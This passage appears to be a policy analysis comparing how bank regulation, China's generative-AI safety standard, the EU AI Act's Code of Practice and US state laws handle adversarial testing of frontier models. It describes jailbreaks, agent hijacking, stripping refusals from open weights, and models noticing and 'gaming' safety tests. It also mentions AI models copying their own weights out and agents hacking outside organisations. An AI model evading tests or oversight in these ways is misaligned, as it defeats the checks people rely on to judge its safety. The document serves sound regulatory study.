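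DORA lets several financial firms that depend on the same technology supplier share a single "pooled" test of it. Frontier AI presents a similar situation, because many companies build products on the same few models. If a bank ran a critical function on a frontier model, the developer's service could fall within the bank's own test under existing law. If governments recognized each other's tests, developers would not have to repeat the same tests for each government, and fewer people would need to handle the text of successful attacks.

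### Where the comparison breaks down

The timetable for banks is much too slow for AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 had a successor within ten weeks, which is less time than even the shortest permitted attack on a bank takes. A three-year cycle could still suit tests of things that change more slowly, such as how a developer detects misuse or protects its model weights, but tests of the models themselves should be timed to releases. DORA already sets a small precedent by requiring the institutions that settle and guarantee securities trades to check for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any software that supports a critical function.

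Banks' security problems are also better understood than those of AI models. The British regulators could match their findings to public catalogues of attack techniques and security measures, and many of the weaknesses had well-known remedies, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. No comparable remedy stops all jailbreaks or prompt injections. AI also has fewer experienced testers. Hardly anyone has spent five years attacking models like today's, since ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so a rule for AI would have to judge testers by what they have broken.

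The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is who a failure hurts. A break-in can lose a bank money and customers, so it has a strong reason to want an honest test, although a serious failure could also damage the wider financial system. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. Tests with no pass or fail work best when the firm wants to find its weaknesses. An AI developer has less to gain from finding them, especially if the result might delay a release, so the regulator would need the power to order repairs and more control over the choice of testers.

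Keeping test results confidential is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. A bank's supervisor can read the findings and press the bank to act, while publishing the details would help thieves. Successful jailbreaks should stay secret too, but buyers of AI agents need to know how often attacks succeed. An attestation like the one banks receive would show them only that the developer had completed a test.

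## China's question banks and pass marks

China's rules for AI services set numerical pass marks, unlike Europe's attack tests for banks, which no bank can fail because the authority certifies only that the test took place. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) specifies how many test questions a provider needs, what share of the answers must be acceptable and how often the model may refuse a harmless question. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and keeps its main numbers.

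The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. It has force because providers must assess the safety of services that could influence public opinion, and file with the authorities, before launch. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, says the 2024 document sets a clear standard for that assessment. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which the rules cover, helped draft the 2025 version.

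### Three sets of questions

The provider writes three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and tests its model on random samples.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

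An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the others are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, or violations of personal rights, such as defamation. People must grade one sample of general answers, and the provider must also use keywords or an automatic classifier to check a sample. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

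The questions that the model must not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. A model therefore can't avoid sensitive subjects by refusing to answer. The same subjects can also come up in the general question bank, where the answers must be politically acceptable.

Under the 2024 document, the provider could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The provider had to submit a report with its filing that gave a result and evidence for every provision. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment. If the provider had missed a mark, it could explain why and describe how it would comply later, and the report's overall conclusion would be that the requirements were "partially met". The document doesn't specify whether the authorities would then reject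 the filing.

The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but puts the bank sizes and the two refusal marks in an appendix labelled "for reference". It also leaves out the rule on signatures. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter provisions can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

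### A model that passes and one that fails

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on the minimum samples. People accept 930 of 1,000 general answers, and the classifier accepts 940. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%), so it passes.

The company then adds a stricter filter. The model now refuses 299 of the questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 24 (8%) of the questions it should answer, so this version fails.

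A model near a pass mark can pass or fail by chance. One that would refuse 93% of all the questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. Neither document limits how often a provider may repeat the test. A provider that drew five fresh samples would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

A model can also get a high average score while failing every question on one subject. A bank of 2,000 general questions needs only 20 on each of the 14 risks outside politics and discrimination. With that minimum, a model could fail every question on ten of those risks, including the disclosure of personal information, and still score 90% on the whole bank if all its other answers were acceptable.

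### Ordinary questions, not attacks

These tests mostly measure whether a model follows content rules under ordinary questioning. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and the translators chose "safety" because the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Neither document requires jailbreaks, repeated attempts at the same question or an attacker who adapts to refusals. The 2025 standard requires providers to watch for injection and other malicious inputs, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs, not by attacking the system.

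None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons or hacking. A provider could include questions about them under terrorism or other illegal content, but it could reach the required numbers of questions without any. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for either. The 2025 standard omits that passage.

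The pass marks would be too lax for these dangers anyway. A model that answered 5% of questions about nerve agents would meet the 95% refusal mark, and an attacker could rephrase the refused questions and try again. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard at least tests models against known attacks.

The 2024 document required measures such as suspending service to a user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Such a limit would stop many persistent attackers early if the provider recognised their inputs as harmful. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own limits.

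Developers can also train a model to do well on the questions. The 2025 standard lists training on a bank of risky questions, followed by a retest, as an acceptable way to improve a model. It doesn't require the company to keep the final test's questions separate from the training questions, and it doesn't specify how many questions must change each month. Because each company writes its own questions, a score of 95% at one company may be less impressive than 91% at another.

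Models may also recognise questions from such tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as US models. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

### What is worth copying

Fixed marks still have advantages. A company knows in advance what it must achieve, and an official can check the arithmetic without being an expert in AI. The tests also take little labor. At two minutes per answer, one person could grade the minimum three samples in about 53 hours, whereas Anthropic's first bounty took thousands of hours. A small company could repeat the Chinese test after every important update, as the standard requires.

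The limit on refusals is the best part to copy. It would have caught Anthropic's overcautious prototype filters if the questions had resembled ordinary traffic. But the Chinese must-answer questions wouldn't reveal whether a model refuses all chemistry questions. For frontier models, the test should include harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as how to store laboratory solvents or fix a software flaw. A regulator should write these questions, keep some secret and set a separate pass mark for each field, so that good answers about history can't offset bad ones about pathogens.

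China's rules give the public much less information than they give the authorities. Providers must tell users about a service's limitations and summarise the models behind it, but the standard doesn't require them to publish test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes research firm SemiAnalysis's study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had published results by launch. The count includes models from before the rules existed, and companies may have tested privately. But the public record doesn't show whether most of these models would pass.

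### When anyone can remove the safeguards

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which limits what a refusal test can show. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on a small set of examples so that it stops refusing (fine-tuning), or edit the refusals out of the weights directly (abliteration).

The Chinese standard covers services offered to the public, so it doesn't clearly apply to publishing weights for others to download. It does require providers of models that run on a customer's device to push security updates when the device is online. The publisher of an open-weight model can't update other people's copies this way.

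CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 it and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the company released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Besides the weak safeguards mentioned earlier, the testers found that the model, when given initial access, took over an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

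CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, covers jailbreaks and agent hijacking. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This ranking is tentative because the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

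GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious wording. The Chinese standard wouldn't penalise this pattern, because it requires models to refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, although CAISI didn't check the answers for accuracy.

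Earlier evaluations gave less favourable results. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, so either the tests were weak in those languages or the published model differed from the service in China. According to NIST, an earlier evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

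CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published weights. One advantage of open-weight models is that evaluators can do this without the developer's cooperation. Z.ai, the developer, had published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. But CAISI tested the model only with its trained refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

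### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can make an open-weight model less dangerous by keeping some knowledge out of it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot's scores come from its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

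| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That is a sacrifice for a company whose competitors advertise their scores, and publishing both figures lets outsiders see its size. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because general programming skill is also useful for hacking. Criminals could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. According to *The most significant finding is not necessarily* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary post written by ChatGPT, the UK institute found in December that the released Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

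The Chinese standard already sets pass marks for training data. When people check a sample of 4,000 items, at least 96% must be free of the listed risks, and when software checks a larger sample, at least 98% must be. These percentages make sense for insults or pornography but are much less useful for dangerous knowledge, because a few good manuals in a huge collection could teach a model what an attacker needs.

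Moonshot's figures also don't show how hard the cuts would be to undo. Someone could fine-tune the released model on the missing material and perhaps recover most of the lost 9.5 points. The cuts would offer little protection if this took an afternoon and a few hundred dollars, but they would stop most attackers if it took a large team and months of computing.

### Tests before the weights go out

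A rule for open-weight models should therefore require a test after fine-tuning. Testers would get the weights and a stated budget of time and computing. They would try to remove the refusals and restore any knowledge the developer had filtered out, then measure what the model could do. The report would give the model's scores before and after these changes, along with their cost. The budget should be generous, because people can keep modifying a released model for years with better tools.

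The pass mark should then apply to the altered model's dangerous capabilities, not its refusals. It should also account for what people can already download. If the altered model is no better at hacking than existing open-weight models, withholding the weights would achieve little. If it would give amateurs substantial new help with a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights private but could still offer the model through a monitored service.

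This test has to come before release. The developer of a closed model can fix a filter or withdraw the model after a bad result, but no developer can recall weights that people have downloaded. The UK institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

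Moonshot already offers its models as a service before publishing the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. For K3.1 Pro, the planned gap was 12 days. The British and American testers published their findings on K3 on July 23, but covered only a small set of hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A law could require a gap long enough for fine-tuning tests in every dangerous field, and require a regulator to review the results before the developer publishes the weights.

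Developers could object that the delay and cost would discourage open releases, which let customers adapt models cheaply and run them on their own machines. Limiting the test to the most capable models would leave most releases unaffected. Foreign releases are harder to regulate. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A country could require the same tests before its government buys such a model or a domestic company offers it as a service, but this would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

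## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and must assess and reduce the risks they find. Unlike China's rules, the Act sets no pass marks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and intrusion.

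Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that a developer must keep for regulators. As adopted in 2024, the list includes the methods and results of evaluations and a detailed description of any internal or external adversarial testing. The Act does not specify how many attacks to run or how strong they must be. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026.

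### Which models and companies are covered

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Training compute is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but a smaller model trained on the wrong material could be more dangerous than a larger one.

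The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025, turns the duties in Article 55 of the Act into ten commitments. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Companies that don't sign it are still bound by the Act, and *Article 55* requires them to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

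The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### How hard developers must attack

Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code mentions red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, but an appendix requires signatories to assess how well their safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)".

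How thoroughly a developer must test a safeguard depends on how much the decision to release the model relies on it. If filters are the main reason a developer considers a model safe, the developer has to attack them thoroughly. Safeguards must also suit the way the developer releases the model, so a developer that plans to publish the weights could hardly justify attacking the model only through the chat window.

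Capability tests must match the skills of the attackers in the relevant scenario, and testers must try to stop the model from hiding what it can do. Where appropriate, testers get access to the model's internal states and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The Code also requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that results must be accurate, relevant to real use and reproducible. Its glossary suggests ways to show accuracy, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating tests with stronger and weaker prompts. These practices would prevent many of the misleading results described in earlier sections. But they are only examples, so a developer could try to show accuracy in other ways.

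The Code's closest equivalent to a minimum testing effort is a suggested duration of at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. This includes designing the test, fixing software errors and analysing the results. One person working eight hours a day would have 160 hours in total. If half of that went on preparation and analysis, the remaining 80 hours would not have been enough to find the universal jailbreak of Anthropic's joint filter, which took 100 hours.

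### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test each risk, and must give them adequate access, information and time. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. The Code doesn't specify when a fee creates financial dependence. A firm with ten clients could probably accept payment from one of them, but a firm that earned most of its income from a single developer would be harder to call independent.

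There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must have either completed the Code's full assessment or reached the market before the Code's publication. For the new model to qualify, three conditions must hold:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
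3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially.

Suppose a company releases a cheaper version of its best model, with a new, faster filter. The new version scores 61% on a set of virology questions, compared with 64% for the original. The benchmark shows that the model knows slightly less virology, but it doesn't test the filter. A company that hadn't attacked the new filter might see no reason to expect a higher risk and skip the outside test that would have found a weakness in it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reject this reasoning because the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty.

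The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model that was better than its predecessor at hacking but not at biology could skip outside evaluation only for biology. The exception probably won't cover many flagship models, since developers usually release those because they are more capable.

The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, it can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because experienced testers are scarce, this exception could matter a lot. The developer also sets the terms of the call, and a low fee or an awkward schedule could discourage good applicants.

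After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data. They also can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These rules would give researchers much of the legal protection they need to check a company's published results, if the company accepts their application.

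### A precise thief and a vague jailbreaker

The Code describes the people who might steal a model's weights in much more detail than the people who might jailbreak it. Signatories must design their security to resist, among others, a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Signatories must also protect against insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

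The Code requires jailbreak testers to match the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", but the developer writes the scenario. One developer could assume a curious student with a free afternoon, and another a professional criminal with automated tools. The Code could have specified a jailbreaker's hours and budget, as its definition of the thief shows.

The duty to test security is weaker than that definition suggests. The Code calls for independent outside reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", but few companies are likely to call their own security team inadequate. It also calls for both frequent red teaming and public bug bounties only "as appropriate". None of the security commitment applies to a model less capable than one whose weights people can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

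The rules for reporting incidents are more exact. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

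### What the AI Office and the public see

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describes how the company ran and scored the tests, what access the testers had, and the known limits of the safeguards. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain which exception applied.

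The report contains at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples let officials see what the test looked like but are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If 1% of the outputs were harmful, five random samples would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime it must submit an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but it can leave out most of the evaluation results. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office saw those results. Even when the full report is on time, the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve it before the model is released, whereas a bank's authority approves the attack plan before the test begins.

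A company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier safety justification. Weakening a filter could be such a change.

The public gets much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and safeguards, but the company can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would help attackers. A sentence stating that the safeguards performed well under adversarial testing might be enough, which is far less detail than Anthropic's tables on prompt injection provide.

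| Subject | What the Code specifies | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Must match the relevant misuse actors | Who those actors are and what resources they have |
| Effort | At least 20 business days suits most evaluations | Number of attempts, hours of actual attack, computing |
| Measure | Results and scoring method go to the AI Office | Attack success rate, time to a universal jailbreak or something else |
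| Grading | Results must be accurate and reproducible | What counts as a success, which grader to use |
| Release decision | Risks must be "acceptable", with a safety margin | The criteria for acceptable risk |
| Publication | A summary where necessary | Whether to include success rates |

The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits these choices somewhat. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice accepted among developers. A company that tested its safeguards only with fixed public prompts would struggle to meet that definition now that Nasr and colleagues have published their October 2025 results. But the definition doesn't determine whether a team should spend 100 hours on a filter or 5,000.

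There is a good case for leaving such numbers out of a law. Automated attackers have improved so much, as the tests of Claude Opus 5 showed, that a fixed attack written into the Code in 2025 might now be nearly worthless. The numbers could instead go in guidance from the AI Office, which is easier to revise. The Code is meant to be read together with any such guidance, so the Office could publish a minimum number of attempts and a standard reporting form without changing the Act. Article 55 also refers to "standardised protocols", and companies that comply with official European standards are presumed to meet the duties those standards cover.

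### The Commission's powers and first requests

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from developers (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), and require safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93). Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

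The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

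Press accounts differ on which developers the Commission asked about security. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes requests to more than 30 developers without separating security from copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about preventing theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. She said it separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mätzler's description fits Virkkunen's account better, because it also says that only some developers were answering questions about systemic risk.

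Virkkunen didn't name any companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In the quoted statement, Virkkunen again named neither company and listed the same subjects as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews may have been describing the August requests, not a second round. Both companies plausibly received a request, but the public evidence is the Euronews report, not a Commission statement.

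These requests matter for adversarial testing because they cover how much access outside evaluators get, which the Code leaves largely to the developer. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

### ENISA's access to two models

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic announced Mythos in April and agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, but the agency didn't get the model until September. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access. OpenAI gave the agency access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on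 September 3.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access to models. The Next Web credits Article 55 with giving regulators the power to examine them, and presents this case as an early example of the Act at work. But a Commission spokesperson quoted by Techzine attributed the access to "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". ENISA's tests therefore show what two companies were willing to allow, and how long one of them took, but not how well the compulsory power works.

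The value of the tests depends on which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, and The Next Web notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed this. If ENISA received a version with strong filters, a poor hacking score could reflect the filters rather than the underlying model's abilities. Techzine reports that ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards.

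### Models that aren't on the market yet

Several incidents in 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to deal with risks from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use.

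Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, and many of its concepts depend on a company placing something on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that goes further and describes testing before release as generally exempt.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) may help the Commission apply the Act to unreleased models that companies use internally. It explains that when a company puts a model into service inside its own systems, the law normally treats the model as being on the market, even if the company doesn't sell it separately. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company that already uses an unreleased frontier model for its own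 work would therefore have difficulty arguing that the Act doesn't apply. It would have a better argument for a model that has only ever run in a test environment.

Even if the duties apply, the strongest remedies (restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model) do little when nobody can buy the model yet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and was now using another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The Code gives regulators some basis for acting, since its signatories have agreed to manage risks during development too.

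### Vague duties and a small office

Many critics accept that the law is strong enough as written but doubt that the Commission can enforce it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the *New York Times* counted about 40 in the AI safety unit in September. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

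A Commission spokesperson replied to calls for new safeguards in September by saying that the EU already had "everything in place". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes further support from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. It also announces a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell the AI Office about tests that a company had left out of its report. The Office has invited bids from outside specialists for technical help, including evaluations of AI agents. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the Commission to give the Office more political backing, resources and expertise.

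Outside experts and contractors can do part of the work. The Dutch central bank's small team relies on experts at the firms it tests, but the AI Office can't do this as easily, since developers don't need its approval for their attack plans. A test on the scale of Anthropic's first bounty, which took an estimated 4,720 hours, would occupy all 36 people for more than three weeks, so they could run only about 15 a year even if they did nothing else.

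The Code's vagueness makes the staff shortage worse. Officials can check a numerical requirement quickly, as China's rules show, but deciding whether an evaluation was "state-of-the-art" takes an expert, and a company that disagrees can afford many experts of its own. More staff and a clearer standard would both help.

The Commission could start by using Article 91 to ask every developer of a model with systemic risk who attacked the model's safeguards, how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. This wouldn't require a new law or a large team, and it would give the AI Office the data it needs to set a reasonable minimum for future tests.

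## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

The EU's Code lets developers make many of the testing decisions, and California's law lets them make nearly all. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but doesn't specify any tests the plan must include. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording.

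All three laws are milder than some earlier proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, and a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original bill required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which follows California's law closely. Illinois added an annual outside audit in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence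 Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety plan and audit in January 2028 |
| Safety plan | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report at release | Summary of risk assessments and their results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
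| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### Which companies and risks the laws cover

A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to perform that many. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers.

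The safety plan must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

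This definition leaves out much of what testers study. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it in an attack on a hospital's computers, a human is overseeing the attack, so it probably doesn't count. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for developers' staff, lists California's category as "autonomous cyberattacks" and the EU's as "cyber offense" (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Most prompt injections do far too little damage to qualify. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without publishing anything about how often its agents follow planted instructions.

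### A duty to follow one's own plan

The laws call the safety plan a "frontier AI framework". Its ten topics include how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, reviews them before release, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. California's list, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, doesn't mention jailbreaks or red teaming and sets no minimum for testing attempts, testing hours or testers' skills. The section on evaluation standards in Kodama and Chen's guide contains only rules from the EU's Code.

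Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined, even if nobody was harmed. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A company that promises 500 hours of expert attacks on its biology filters and completes 450 has broken the law. The Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation against a company that promises "appropriate adversarial testing" and spends ten hours on it.

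A company can also change its plan, and SB 53 doesn't prohibit it from weakening a commitment. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which helps critics. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its safety policy.

New York's version may prove stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, while Kodama and Chen expect New York's to be more detailed. The topics are the same, but the words "in detail" in New York's law would help the state argue that a promise of "appropriate adversarial testing" doesn't meet the requirement. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements.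 SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power to write rules.

### What companies must publish and report

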